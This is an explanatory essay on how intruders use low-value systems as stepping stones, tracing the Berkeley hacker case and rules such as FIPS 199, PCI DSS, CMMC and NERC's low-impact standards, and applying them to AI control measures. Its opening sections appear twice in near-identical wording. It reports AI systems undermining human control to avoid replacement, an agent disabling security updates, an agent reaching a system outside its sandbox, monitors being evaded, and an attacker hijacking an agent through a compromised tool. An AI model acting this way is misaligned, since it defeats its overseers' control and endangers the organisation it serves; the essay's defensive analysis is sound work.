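# Non-critical systems as stepping stones, and what AI control measures should cover

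## Critical assets, stepping stones and AI control measures

Organisations give the strongest protection to their critical assets, the few computer systems whose loss would hurt most. Their other systems are non-critical and get less protection, because losing one of them would do little harm by itself. An intruder can exploit this difference by entering a non-critical system and using it as a stepping stone, meaning only as a way to reach another system. Companies that build AI face a version of the same problem when they decide which of their systems, and which actions of their models, to guard most closely.

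An early and unusually well-documented case began in August 1986 at Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory, a research institute in California. *Stalking the Wily Hacker* (1988), by the astronomer Clifford Stoll, describes the first sign as an accounting error involving a user account created without a billing address. The staff removed the account and found that the intruder was still there. They then made the odd decision to let him carry on while they printed out everything he typed and traced his connections. The trace took nearly a year and ended in Germany. Over ten months they watched him attack about 450 computers and get into more than 30.

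The Berkeley laboratory did no classified research and had few military contracts. The intruder had gained full control of machines there, but he mostly used them as a stepping stone to MILNET, a network of unclassified US military computers, where he searched for files on subjects such as nuclear weapons and missile defence. He used others too. For a while his calls came through the modems of a defence contractor in Virginia, and he also took over computers at a university in Bremen and used its links to connect around the world.

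The laboratory had given little thought to security because its research was public and the staff had assumed, in Stoll's words, that "nobody would be interested in us". They were mostly right about the research, but the intruder wanted the laboratory's network connections. Stoll noticed the same problem on a smaller scale in computers used only to send work to larger machines. Their owners often left them unprotected because they had little computing power, yet they were widely networked and held many passwords for other systems.

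### The terms, in one small office

The vocabulary of this field is not settled. NIST's *Glossary* gathers definitions from the publications of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology and a few other official documents, but the institute cautions that most of them are not "official" or "preferred" for any particular field. It therefore helps to define a few terms using an example, in this case an accountant's office.

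The office has a server with the tax records of several hundred clients, a computer at the reception desk, some laptops, and a printer that also scans. Each of these is an asset, meaning something of value to its owner, and so are the records. The records server is the critical asset, whereas if someone wiped the printer, the office would lose only an afternoon of work.

The printer sends its scans to the records server, so the person who installed it stored a password on the printer. That password is a credential, which is a password, key or token that proves the holder's identity to a system. A privilege is something the server then allows the holder to do, such as reading a folder, writing to it or creating new accounts. The installer was in a hurry and used an administrator's account, so the printer has the privilege of reading every client's file, although it only needs to save scans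 to one folder. Giving it access to only that folder would follow least privilege, the rule that each user or program gets only the access its task needs.

Now suppose the receptionist looks after the printer and keeps its settings password on the reception computer. An intruder who got into that computer could move on to the printer, and from there to the tax records. Moving from one system to others after the first entry is called lateral movement. Even if the office has blocked any direct connection between the reception computer and the records server, the intruder can still get to the records through the printer. This indirect access is called transitive access. A system's reach is everything that someone in control of it can access, directly or through other systems.

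Reach can be drawn as a diagram with a dot for each system and an arrow from A to B wherever control of A is enough to get into B. The reach of A is every system you can get to from A by following the arrows. Here the chain is reception computer → printer → records server. A system's own value doesn't depend on the arrows, but its reach can change when an arrow changes anywhere in the office. For example, if the present printer, which holds a password, replaced one that held none, the reception computer's reach grew even though nobody touched that computer.

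An arrow only means that a way exists. Stoll's intruder tried the most obvious ways into roughly 220 available computers and got into about 5 per cent of them, which was enough because he had so many to try.

Segmentation means dividing a network so that access to one part does not give access to the rest. The office could put the printer and the reception computer in a separate part that can send out only scans, and only to one folder. Scope is the set of systems, models and actions to which a rule or safeguard applies. If the accountant's security policy requires a review of every login "on systems that hold client records", the printer is outside the scope of that rule because it holds no client records, even though it holds the password to them.

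For an AI developer, the equivalent of the tax records is usually the model weights, the learned numbers that make up an AI model, because anyone who has them can run the model.

### What AI control measures do

An AI control measure is a safeguard that limits or monitors what an AI system does, whatever the system's aims. These measures are needed mainly because of agents, which are AI models that act through tools such as a browser, a company's software, or a shell (a program for typing commands to a computer). If the accountant installs an agent to chase clients for missing paperwork, the agent will need access to email, the calendar and part of the records server.

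The most drastic measure is a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to confine what runs inside it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific survey guided by over 100 experts, describes sandboxing as limiting the ways an agent can directly influence the world, for instance by stopping it from posting to the internet or editing a computer's files. This makes an agent much easier to oversee, but it also rules out some jobs that require acting on the world, such as chasing paperwork, where the agent has to send email.

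Network limits determine which other machines the agent's environment can contact. A working sandbox needs both these limits and file isolation. *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), a survey of safety research from Singapore's AI safety institute (Singapore AISI) with a companion report on agents, includes this argument from the AI company Anthropic. File isolation protects the system from alteration, and network isolation keeps data from leaving. If a developer uses only one, a compromised agent can get around it through the other. Singapore AISI reports that OpenAI's coding agent Codex has both, with network access off by default and file edits restricted to the current workspace.

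Restricted permissions apply the principle of least privilege to agents. An office administrator sets an employee's permissions once and rarely revisits them, but Singapore AISI wants an agent to have only the minimum permissions for its current task and context, so it would have different permissions for drafting reminders and for filing tax returns. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and five other national agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, similarly recommends credentials that expire when the job is complete and a check of the agent's authorisation at every request. If authorisation is checked only at start-up, an intruder can keep using a permission long after the agent has stopped needing it.

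Monitoring means that people or programs watch a model's inputs and outputs, its tool calls, its internal computations, or the reasoning it writes before answering. If they see signs of trouble, they can log the event, block the action or shut the system down. Deployers widely use monitors, which prevent many accidental harms but work less well against attacks designed to evade them. Training a model on a monitor's scores can also make its written reasoning less revealing. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners add that tools perform many of an agent's actions and may run outside the area that the monitoring covers.

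Human approval makes certain actions wait for a person's consent. The six agencies suggest it for system resets, outgoing network traffic and the deletion of critical records, and they want designers or operators, never the agent, to decide which actions need it. Approval has well-known weaknesses, since some decisions come too fast for anyone to review and people tend to trust automated systems more than they should. It can also miss a harmful sequence of actions, because people rate each action's impact separately and an agent can chain together actions that each look minor. The agencies seem aware of this, since they ask for controls that stop an agent approved for low-risk tasks from moving on to riskier ones by itself.

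### Two kinds of actor

These measures have to address both outside threats to an agent and risks from the agent's own behaviour, which the six agencies treat separately.

An outside intruder starts with no rightful access, but he has a purpose, can choose his entrance from everything the organisation has connected to the outside world, and can wait. Stoll's intruder set up an account on one obscure computer, left it alone for six months, and then used it to enter other machines. Because an outside intruder lacks permission, login checks and alarms for unfamiliar accounts at least target the right problem, unauthorised access.

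An AI system starts with credentials, tools and a task from its operator, so a login check will not keep it out. It can weaken security without any hostile aim. The agencies give the example of an agent told to maximise a system's uptime, which turns off security updates because they require restarts. But the operator has more control over an agent's circumstances than over an intruder's. The operator chooses where the agent starts, down to the individual file, and can record what it does and switch it off.

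People disagree about how much hostile intent to expect from AI systems, and the evidence comes largely from controlled experiments. In July 2026, Singapore AISI noted that AI systems in certain test scenarios had used what ability they had to undermine human control, for example to avoid being replaced by another model. It also judged that they were not yet capable enough for loss of control, which it defines as AI systems operating outside human control with no clear path to regaining it. But the question of what to protect arises well before that point, as soon as an agent gets into one system that its operator never meant it to use, perhaps through a supporting service that its sandbox depends on, as happened at OpenAI in July 2026.

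An outsider can also gain an insider's starting position. In one of the agencies' scenarios, an organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to its finances, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only at installation. A malicious actor then compromises a low-risk tool that the agent uses, and through it gains the agent's privileges. The attacker can now change contracts and approve payments, and the logs look normal because a trusted agent carried out every step. The scenario is hypothetical, so it is not evidence of how often such attacks happen, but it has the same structure as the Berkeley case, with the low-risk tool in place of the laboratory.

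### Value, connections or both

Should an organisation decide how much protection to give a system based on the system's own value (the harm its loss would directly cause), its connections (what someone could reach from it), or both?

The argument for prioritizing protection by value is that the serious harm happens at the asset. A strong barrier there works against every route, including routes nobody has thought of, while closing one stepping stone leaves the others open. Stoll accepted this about his own laboratory, writing that throwing the intruder out "would hardly have cut his access to MILNET". Protection also takes a lot of work. Berkeley would have had to rebuild all its software and recertify more than a thousand users to be certain its systems were clean, and the staff judged that impractical. The military's rule was based on value. Regulations barred classified computers from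 MILNET, and this seems to have worked, because the intruder was persistent but found little that was not already public.

I would not lean too hard on that success.

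## Critical assets, stepping stones and AI control measures

Organisations designate the few computer systems whose loss would hurt most as critical assets and give those the strongest protection. Non-critical systems get less because losing one of them would do little harm by itself. An intruder can exploit this difference by entering a non-critical system and using it as a stepping stone, a system that interests him only as a way to reach another. Companies that build AI face a similar problem when they decide which of their systems, and which actions of their models, to guard most closely.

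*Stalking the Wily Hacker* (1988), by the astronomer Clifford Stoll, documents an early case in unusual detail. It began in August 1986 at Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory, a research institute in California. The first sign was an accounting error, which arose because someone had created a user account with no billing address. The staff removed the account but found that the intruder was still there. They made the odd decision to let him continue while they printed out everything he typed and traced his connections. The trace took nearly a year and led to Germany. Over ten months, they watched him attack about 450 computers and get into more than 30.

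Hardly any of this had to do with the Berkeley laboratory, which did no classified research and had few military contracts. The intruder had gained full control of machines there, but he mostly used them to reach MILNET, a network of unclassified US military computers, where he searched for files on subjects such as nuclear weapons and missile defence. He also used other stepping stones. For a while his calls came through the modems of a defence contractor in Virginia, and he took control of a system at a university in Bremen and used its links to connect around the world.

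The laboratory had given little thought to security because its research was public and the staff had assumed, in Stoll's words, that "nobody would be interested in us". The intruder was mostly uninterested in the research but wanted the laboratory's network connections. Stoll noticed the same problem on a smaller scale in computers used mainly to send work to other machines. Their owners often left them unprotected because they had little computing power, yet they were widely networked and held passwords for other systems.

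### The terms, in one small office

The vocabulary of this field is not settled. NIST's *Glossary* collects definitions from the publications of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology and a few other official documents, but the institute cautions that most of them are not "official" or "preferred" for any particular field. This section therefore uses an accountant's office as an example to define a few terms.

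The office has a server with the tax records of several hundred clients, a reception computer, some laptops, and a large printer that also scans. These devices and the records themselves are all assets, meaning things of worth to their owner. The records server is the critical asset, whereas if someone wiped the printer, the office would lose an afternoon of work.

The printer sends its scans to the records server, so the person who installed it stored a password in it. That password is a credential, which is a password, key or token that proves the holder's identity to a system. A privilege is something the server then allows the holder to do, such as reading a folder, writing to it or creating new accounts. The installer was in a hurry and used an administrator's account, so the printer can read every client's file, although it only needs to save scans to one folder. Under least privilege,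 the rule that each user or program gets only the access its task needs, the printer would have access only to that folder.

Suppose the receptionist looks after the printer and keeps its settings password on the reception computer. An intruder who got into that computer could go on to the printer, and from the printer to the tax records. Moving from one system to others after the first entry is called lateral movement. Even if the office has blocked direct connections between the reception computer and the records server, the reception computer still gives access to the records through the printer. Security specialists call this transitive access. A system's reach is everything that someone in control of it can access, directly or through other systems.

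Reach can be shown as a graph, with a dot for each system and an arrow from A to B wherever control of A is enough to get into B. The reach of A is every system that a chain of arrows from A leads to. Here the chain is reception computer → printer → records server. A system's own value does not depend on the arrows, but its reach can depend on arrows anywhere in the office. If the old printer held no password, replacing it with the current one increased the reception computer's reach, even though nobody touched the reception computer.

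An arrow means only that a way exists. Stoll's intruder tried the most obvious ways into roughly 220 available computers and got into about 5 per cent of them, which was enough because he had so many to try.

Segmentation means dividing a network so that access to one part does not give access to the rest. The office could put the printer and the reception computer in a separate part that can send out only scans, and only to one folder. Scope is the set of systems, models and actions to which a rule or safeguard applies. If the accountant's security policy required a review of every login "on systems that hold client records", the rule's scope would not include the printer, which holds the password to those records but not the records themselves.

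An AI developer's counterpart to the tax records is usually the model weights, the learned numbers that make up an AI model, because anyone who has them can run the model.

### What AI control measures do

An AI control measure is a safeguard that limits what an AI system can do or monitors what it does, whatever the system's aims. Such measures are needed mainly because of agents, which are AI models that act through tools such as a browser, a company's software, or a shell (a program for typing commands to a computer). If the accountant installs an agent to chase clients for missing paperwork, it will need access to email, the calendar and part of the records server.

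The most drastic measure is a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to confine what runs inside it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific survey guided by over 100 experts, describes sandboxing as limiting how an agent can directly influence the world, for instance by stopping it from posting to the internet or editing a computer's files. This makes the agent much easier to oversee, but it also rules out some jobs that require acting on the world. An agent that chases paperwork, for example, has to send email.

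Network limits determine which other machines the agent's environment can contact. *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), a survey of safety research from Singapore's AI safety institute (Singapore AISI) with a companion report on agents, includes an argument from the AI company Anthropic that a working sandbox needs both network and file isolation. File isolation protects the system from alteration, and network isolation keeps data from leaving. If a developer isolates only one, a compromised agent can use the other to get around the restriction. Singapore AISI describes OpenAI's coding agent Codex as having both, with network access off by default and file edits limited to the current workspace.

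Restricted permissions are least privilege applied to agents. An office administrator might set an employee's permissions once and rarely revisit them, but Singapore AISI wants an agent to have only the minimum permissions for its current task and context. Drafting reminders and filing tax returns would therefore come with different permissions. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with five other national agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, similarly recommends credentials that expire when the job is complete and a check of the agent's authorisation at every request. If the only check is at start-up, an intruder can keep using a permission long after the agent has stopped needing it.

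Monitoring means that people or programs watch a model's inputs, outputs, tool calls, internal computations or written reasoning. If they see a sign of trouble, they can log the event, block the action or shut the system down. Monitors are common and prevent many accidental harms, but they work less well against attacks designed to evade them. Training a model on a monitor's scores can also make its written reasoning reveal less. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners add that tools perform many of an agent's actions and may run outside the area that the monitoring covers.

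Human approval makes certain actions wait for a person's consent. The six agencies suggest it for system resets, outgoing network traffic and the deletion of critical records, and they want designers or operators, never the agent, to decide which actions need it. Approval has well-known weaknesses, since some decisions come too fast for anyone to review and people tend to trust automated systems more than they should. It also depends on someone sorting actions by their impact, but an agent can chain together actions that each look minor. The agencies seem aware of this, since they ask for controls that stop an agent with approval for low-risk tasks from moving on to riskier ones by itself.

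### Two kinds of actor

These measures have to address both threats to an agent from outside actors and risks from the agent's own behaviour, a distinction the six agencies make.

An outside intruder has a purpose but starts with no rightful access. He can choose to enter through any system the organisation has connected to the outside world, and he can wait. Stoll's intruder set up an account on one obscure computer, left it alone for six months, and then came back and used it to enter other machines. Login checks and alarms for unfamiliar accounts are at least suited to this threat, because the intruder lacks permission.

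An AI system starts inside its operator's systems with the credentials, tools and task it has been given, so a login check will not keep it out. It can weaken security without any hostile aim. The agencies give the example of an agent instructed to maximise a system's uptime, which turns off security updates because they require restarts. However, the operator has more control over an agent than over an intruder, because the operator chooses where the agent starts, down to the individual file, and can record what it does and switch it off.

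It is uncertain how much hostile behaviour to expect from AI systems. In July 2026 Singapore AISI noted that in certain test scenarios AI systems had used what ability they had to undermine human control, for example to avoid being replaced. It also reported that they were not yet capable enough to cause loss of control, by which it means AI systems operating outside human control with no clear path to regaining it. But the question of what to protect arises even in much less serious cases, such as when an agent gets into one system that its operator never meant it to use. An agent might do this through a supporting service that its sandbox depends on, as happened at OpenAI in July 2026.

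The two actors can also be combined, when an outsider gains an insider's starting position. In one of the agencies' scenarios, an organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to its finances, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only once, at installation. An attacker compromises a low-risk tool that the agent uses and gains the agent's privileges, which allow him to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent carried out every step. The scenario is hypothetical, so it does not show how often such attacks happen, but it has the same structure as the Berkeley case, with the low-risk tool in place of the laboratory.

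### Value, connections or both

Should an organisation decide how much to protect a system based on the system's own value (the direct harm from losing it), its connections (what someone could reach from it), or both?

The argument for protecting systems according to their value is that the serious harm happens at the critical asset. A strong barrier there works against every route, including routes nobody has thought of, while closing one stepping stone leaves the others open. Stoll acknowledged that throwing the intruder out of his own laboratory "would hardly have cut his access to MILNET". Securing stepping stones can also take a lot of work. To be certain its systems were clean, Berkeley would have had to rebuild them all from source code and recertify more than a thousand users, which the staff judged impractical. The military had a rule based on value, and it seems to have worked.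 Regulations barred classified computers from MILNET, and the intruder, though persistent, found little that was not already public.

That success needs some qualification, because owners can misjudge what a system is worth. The little the intruder found included abstracts of US Army plans for nuclear, biological and chemical warfare in central Europe, which nobody had classified. He also got into a computer that was controlling a medical experiment, and Stoll thought the intruder might have severely injured a patient. The military's success also depended on a decision about connections. It used value to choose which machines to keep off the network, and that isolation protected them.

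The argument for classifying systems by their connections is that intruders choose an entry point by how easy it is to break into and where it leads, not by how important its owner thinks it is. Berkeley's computers were weakly protected because their contents were public, and weak protection and good links to other systems were what the intruder needed. However, almost every system on a well-connected network leads to something important, so an organisation that classified systems by reach alone might put nearly all of them in its top class. The class would then no longer separate the most critical systems from the rest.

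The best short reason to use both value and reach is that they supply different information, and the simplest remedy often needs both. If the accountant knows that the records are valuable and that the printer leads to them, he can change the permissions on one account instead of guarding the printer like the records server. The six agencies' advice also combines the two. They tell organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, which is a rule about value, and to adopt segmentation and least privilege, which deal with connections. This approach requires somebody to know what connects to what and to keep that knowledge current. Stoll admits that Berkeley had never examined its networks for the cross-links where an intruder might hide. An agent whose permissions change with every task would alter the connections several times a day.

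## How security rules decide which systems to protect

Most official rules start with a system's value, because an owner can judge that without first tracing everything the system connects to. The basic rule for US federal agencies is NIST's *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems* (2004), usually called FIPS 199. It covers all federal information and systems except classified information and national security systems. The rules for the North American power grid later adopted graded levels, an idea taken from NIST.

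### Rating by impact

An agency begins with the kinds of information a system holds, such as contract files or payroll records, and estimates the harm if each kind lost its confidentiality, integrity or availability. Information loses confidentiality when the wrong people see it, integrity when someone alters or destroys it, and availability when the people who need it cannot get at it. The harm is low if the effect would be limited, moderate if serious, and high if severe or catastrophic. After a low-impact loss the agency can still do its main jobs, though noticeably less well, while a high-impact loss may leave it unable to do one of them at all or may cause deaths.

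The result is a security category (SC), which NIST writes in this form:

SC = {(confidentiality, impact), (integrity, impact), (availability, impact)}

Most systems hold several kinds of information, so the agency takes the highest value for each of confidentiality, integrity and availability and applies it to the whole system. NIST gives the example of a power plant control system that distributes electricity to a large military base and holds both live sensor data and routine office paperwork.

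| | Confidentiality | Integrity | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor data | not applicable | high | high |
| Administrative information | low | low | low |
| Control system, first result | low | high | high |
| Control system, after adjustment | moderate | high | high |

The plant's managers see no harm in a stranger reading the sensor data, but great harm in false or missing readings. An agency can mark confidentiality "not applicable" for some information but never for a system, because every system has its own settings and passwords to protect. In the last row, the managers raised confidentiality to moderate because they thought a leak of information about the control system itself could do more damage than a leak of the paperwork.

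Two years later, NIST's *Minimum Security Requirements for Federal Information and Information Systems* (2006), known as FIPS 200, set a system's overall level to the highest of its three values. The power plant's control system is therefore high-impact, and would be even if only one of its values were high. NIST's reason is that the three kinds of loss depend on each other, so a compromise of one usually affects the rest. The overall level determines which of three standard lists of safeguards the agency must start from. Agencies can tailor the list, but they cannot get a waiver from the standard.

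The rules therefore use an estimate of harm to set the minimum safeguards for a system. That estimate depends heavily on the judgment of the person making it. NIST's *Guide for Mapping Types of Information and Information Systems to Security Categories* (2008) includes a completed form for the same power plant, in which the starting values for energy supply information are low for confidentiality, integrity and availability. The people filling in the form raised them to moderate, high and high, and recorded their reasons. If they had accepted the starting values, they would have rated a control system that lives depend on as low-impact.

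### How far the rating captures reach

The formula measures the harm that losing a system would cause, but not what an attacker could reach from it. Suppose the accountant's reception computer holds only the appointments diary and the password to the printer's settings. The diary rates low in all three positions, so the computer counts as low-impact. But an attacker could use the password to get into the printer, and from there reach every client's tax records.

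A footnote to NIST's FIPS 199 requires an agency to protect password files, encryption keys and similar data on a system to the same level as the most sensitive user information the system handles. On the reception computer, that information is the diary, so the rule requires only as much protection for the password as for the diary, whatever the password opens.

In another footnote, NIST accepts that running programs also need protection and could have their own ratings, but it leaves them out "in the interest of simplification". It assumes that the information on a system gives a good enough idea of the worst case. That seems reasonable for harm to the system itself, but less so for a stepping stone. An intruder who controls the programs can use the machine's network connections, and the information stored on the machine doesn't limit where those connections lead.

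The 2008 guide goes much further. Under "critical system functionality", NIST describes a case nearly identical to the reception computer, in which a system handles only low-impact information but breaking its access controls might give some form of access to other systems. NIST says the agency should then consider how sensitive and critical all those systems are, including those an intruder could reach only indirectly. It also warns that an intruder who can alter information may use an agency's system as a proxy for attacks on others.

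The guide tells agencies only to consider what else a system can reach. It has no procedure for tracing indirect access and no rule for how far to raise a rating once that access is found. Under a strict reading, every system would get the rating of the most important thing it can reach, which would put too many systems in the top class. An agency could also consider indirect access briefly and leave the rating at low.

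NIST has a definite rule for one class of system, general support systems such as shared networks, server farms and large data stores. The guide gives each of these the highest rating of any system it supports. A shared network needs this rule because it has no information of its own for the formula to rate. The rule does not cover an ordinary desktop computer that holds a useful password, so that computer gets a higher rating only if someone decides that it should.

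NIST's *Guide for Mapping Types of Information and Systems to Security Categories* (2024) is a working draft meant to replace an older edition. It proposes changes mainly to handle privacy better and to match newer NIST guidance. The older edition was still in use in April 2026, when NIST's *Federal Cybersecurity and Privacy Professionals Forum* (2026) listed that edition's appendices as a newly released dataset.

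Impact ratings also have an incentive problem. A higher rating requires more safeguards, and the office that owns the system often pays for them, so it has a reason to rate the system too low. NIST tries to counter this by making the rating an organisation-wide task that involves senior officials. But these officials may be better at spotting an underrated database than an underrated connection to other systems, because the form has a box for each kind of information and none for what the system can reach.

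### Rating by mission

MITRE, a non-profit company that runs research centres for the US government, developed crown jewels analysis to find the computer systems that matter most to an organisation's mission. Analysts draw a layered map with the mission's objectives at the top, followed by the tasks that serve them, the information and functions those tasks need, and the computers and software that supply them. For each link, they ask people who know the work what would happen to the upper item if the lower one failed. The upper item might fail too, run badly, carry on with a workaround or be barely affected. By tracing these failures upwards, the analysts identify the crown jewels, which are the machines whose failure could stop the mission.

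Ranking systems by how much work depends on them is better than an inventory of sensitive data at finding dull but essential equipment. In an accountant's office, a small server that checks everybody's password would hold no tax records, but it would rank near the top because no one could work without it.

The reception computer would hardly appear on the map, because if it broke in the middle of tax season, the staff would write appointments on paper. A dependency map records what the mission needs to keep going, not what an intruder could use to get in. Shared services such as the password server fit both descriptions, but an intruder could also get in through a machine that the office could easily do without. MITRE's method does go on to study how an attacker might reach the crown jewels, which can bring some of these machines back into the analysis, but by then the analysts have already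 chosen which systems to study attacks on.

The US government's High Value Asset programme turns the same idea into an official list. Under a 2018 memorandum from the White House budget office, an agency can designate a system if its information is especially valuable to the government or its adversaries, if the agency can't perform its essential functions in time without it, or if it has a critical role in keeping the civilian government as a whole secure. Listed systems get extra attention, which for some includes an outside team that tests their defences and reviews their design.

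The security role is the part of the programme that comes closest to rating systems by their connections. It lets an agency list a service that holds little of interest but that many other agencies rely on to check identities. Even so, agencies write the lists themselves, and listing a system subjects it to inspections and deadlines. A list also has to stay fairly short to be useful. A short list suits a programme meant to direct scarce experts to the most important systems, but the route to a listed system may then run through dozens of unlisted ones.

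### Rules that follow connections

The payment card industry's security standard, PCI DSS, binds businesses that handle card payments, mostly through their contracts with banks and card companies. It instead starts with the systems that store, process or transmit card data, then adds any system that connects to them or could affect their security. The industry's guidance on scope calls these added systems "connected-to" or "security-impacting" systems. They include a server that checks logins for the card systems, a firewall that separates the card systems from the rest of the network, and a computer that can reach the card systems only through another machine.

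If the accountant took card payments on one computer and managed it from the reception computer, both would be in scope, although only one handles card numbers. Scoping uses a map of card data and connections to decide whether each system is in scope and, if so, which requirements apply to it. The guidance tells businesses to start by assuming that everything is in scope and to remove a system only after confirming that it cannot affect the card systems, either directly or through another in-scope machine. This default is sensible because a system the owner forgets about, such as a printer, stays in scope.

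Businesses save money by keeping systems out of scope, so they work hard at it. This often serves the standard's purpose. A shop that puts its card terminals on a separate network, or replaces stored card numbers with meaningless substitute codes, leaves less for an intruder to find. But a shop can also redraw its network diagram without changing the network. To catch this, the current standard requires businesses to confirm their scope at least once a year and after significant changes, and to test whether the separation works. A changed firewall rule may still go unnoticed until the next test. The standard also protects only card data, so a network that leads to every employee's medical history but to no card data is out of scope.

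The US Defense Department's Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which began to appear in contracts in November 2025, sorts a contractor's equipment more finely. The information at stake is controlled unclassified information, meaning government information that is sensitive but not classified. For the certification's middle level, the main categories are these:

- CUI assets handle the controlled information, and assessors check them against all the requirements.
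- Security protection assets, such as a firewall or a monitoring service, defend the others. Assessors check them against the requirements relevant to that job.
- Contractor risk managed assets could handle the information, but the contractor has policies to prevent it.
- Specialised assets include test equipment, factory machinery and government-owned devices that the contractor may be unable to secure in the usual way.
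- Out-of-scope assets cannot handle the information, do not protect anything that does, and are physically or logically separate from it.

Contractor risk managed assets are an odd category when the concern is stepping stones. They can share a network with computers that hold controlled information. At the certification's middle level, the contractor has to list these assets and document how it manages their risk. If the documents look adequate, the assessor normally inspects no further, apart from a limited check if something raises doubts. How closely anyone inspects a machine therefore depends a good deal on how the contractor intends to use it, which an intruder can ignore. At the highest level, this allowance is gone, and assessors treat these machines like the ones that hold the information.

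CMMC also has an exemption for remote desktops. The controlled information stays on a remote server, and the employee's laptop receives only an image of the screen and sends back keystrokes and mouse movements. If the contractor has configured the connection so that nothing else passes, the laptop is out of scope. An attacker who has taken over the laptop can still watch the screen and type into the remote session, so the exemption is reasonable only as a rule about where information is stored.

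Microsoft's clean source principle leads to the opposite answer. It requires anything that controls a system, which Microsoft calls a security dependency, to be at least as trustworthy as the system itself. If an administrator's laptop controls a management server, and the management server controls the records server, then the laptop also controls the records server and needs the same protection. By this reasoning, a server is only as safe as the least trustworthy laptop used to administer it, however little data the laptop stores. Microsoft also applies the principle to hardware and software installation files, and it is now used alongside zero trust, an approach in which a system checks each request wherever on the network it comes from.

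Under this principle, the accountant can either guard the printer as carefully as the records server or remove the administrator's password from it. Much of the principle's practical value is that it prompts people to do the second. Organisations that follow it usually end up cutting connections, because otherwise they would have to protect office equipment as heavily as their critical systems.

The clean source principle has limits. The chain of control has no obvious end, so the top class can become very large once an organisation includes its backup software, its update servers and the firms that supply them. The principle also covers only control, which is narrower than reach. A reporting program that can read every client's file but change nothing does not control the records server, yet whoever takes over that program can copy every file. Unlike the card and defence rules, the principle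 is design advice from a software company, so no assessor checks an organisation's decision to leave out an awkward dependency.

### The power grid's low-impact sites

The North American power grid is a useful test case because its regulators began with a short list of critical assets, widened the rules to cover almost everything, and then re-examined the systems they had rated least important. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) develops the standards, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them in the United States.

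NERC's *Low Impact Criteria Review Report* (2022) recounts that the early versions of the cybersecurity standards let each company use its own method to decide which of its assets were critical. The standards applied in full to the computers supporting those assets and not at all to any others, so a company that found nothing critical had very little to do. In April 2009 Michael Assante, then NERC's chief security officer, wrote to the industry that only 29 per cent of the owners and operators of power stations had reported any critical assets. He asked companies to start again by assuming that everything was critical and then ruling things out.

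The fifth version of the standards replaced the companies' own methods with one set of criteria and three levels. Roughly, the high level covers computer systems at control centres that run large parts of the grid, and the medium level covers those at smaller control centres, the larger power stations and the most important substations. Every other computer system that could disturb the grid within 15 minutes is low-impact and has to meet some basic requirements. This brought millions of devices into scope. To keep the work manageable, companies protect low-impact systems site by site and don't have to list and secure each device.

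A computer system's rating, one of the three levels, depends on how much grid equipment the system could disrupt. The rating applies to the system rather than the site, so a device that controls a single minor line stays low-impact even if it sits in the same substation as one controlling a major line. NERC states explicitly that a system does not get a higher rating for being near a more important one. This makes sense for physical distance, but if the two devices share a network, the minor device's rating does not reflect whether an intruder could move from it to the other.

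One threshold had the side effect of making some plants more secure. A computer system is rated medium-impact if it could affect 1,500 megawatts or more of generation at a plant. If a plant has two 800-megawatt units on one undivided control network, a single fault or intrusion could stop both, and the combined 1,600 megawatts puts the system over the threshold. Many owners in this position divided their networks so that no one system could affect both units. The owners then had lower ratings and fewer rules to follow, which was justified because an intruder in one half of the plant could now do less. The wish to escape a rule had also produced the empty lists of 2009, but now a company could lower its rating only by changing what its systems were able to do.

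NERC's board had already asked about low-impact systems in 2017, when it adopted rules on supplier security that applied only to the medium and high levels. Data from the companies showed that the great majority of low-impact computers at power stations were at sites producing less than 500 megawatts. Losing one such site would generally have only local effects, but a coordinated attack that took control of many could affect an entire interconnection, one of the large regions in which the grid operates as a single system. In December 2020, investigators disclosed that intruders had tampered with Orion, SolarWinds' widely used network management product. Two months later, the board ordered a full review of the low-impact criteria.

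The review team confirmed that each low-impact system, taken alone, has little effect on the grid. Operators build the grid to survive the loss of any single part, and it makes little difference whether lightning or an intruder causes the loss. The danger came from attacks on many sites at once. The team compared eight ways of carrying out such an attack, ranking them by ease, likely effect and probability, and put unauthorised remote access and self-spreading malicious software at the top.

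It then compared those methods with the existing requirements and found five gaps:

- Companies did not have to check the identity of remote users before letting them onto networks with low-impact systems. The team gave this high priority, since such networks were easy to compromise and the remedy could be cheap.
- They did not have to look for malicious traffic to and between low-impact sites. This was also a high priority.
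- They did not have to protect most communications that crossed public networks. The team rated this medium, partly because nobody knew how many sites were exposed.
- They did not have to assess the risks of the products they bought for these sites, which was again a medium priority.
- An intruder could physically enter a site without anyone detecting it. The team considered this expensive to fix and unlikely to matter much, and rated it low.

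The lack of identity checks matters most for lateral movement, because a user who could get into one site's network might reach many others without having to prove who he was. Even where a company asked for a password, the rules did not require a second proof of identity, so one stolen password might give access to several sites.

The team had found no individual site more important than its rating, so it left the rating criteria alone and recommended more requirements for the low level. NERC also worried that treating every small device individually would draw attention and resources away from the systems that mattered most. However, the review was mainly about coordinated attacks, in which hundreds of weak sites must be hit together to cause serious harm. It was much less useful for understanding stepping stones such as the Berkeley laboratory, because an attacker needs only one.

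That second case came up when FERC considered the resulting standard, CIP-003-11. The standard requires companies to check the identity of remote users, protect passwords and similar information in transit, and look for malicious traffic in all communications with low-impact sites that outsiders can reach over a network. Two members of the public, Tammer Haddad and Michael Ravnitzky, argued that these requirements were incomplete. Haddad objected that a company would have to detect an intruder but do little about him, so he could stay and move on to other systems. Ravnitzky pointed out that the proposal did not explicitly address lateral movement, and he wanted it to require segmentation or an equivalent.

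FERC's *Order No. 918; Critical Infrastructure Protection Reliability Standard CIP-003-11* (2026) approved the standard on 19 March without those additions. The commission answered that companies must already have plans for responding to incidents, and that NERC was working on better guidance. It also expected the new identity and detection requirements to help against an intruder who moves from a low-impact system to a medium- or high-impact one. Those requirements were written for coordinated attacks, but they probably will help, because an identity check hinders both kinds of attack. The commission relied on this side benefit and turned down a request for a study that would have mapped how a compromise at a low-impact site could spread. On the same day, FERC (2026) approved a new definition of "control center", a term that many of the higher ratings depend on.

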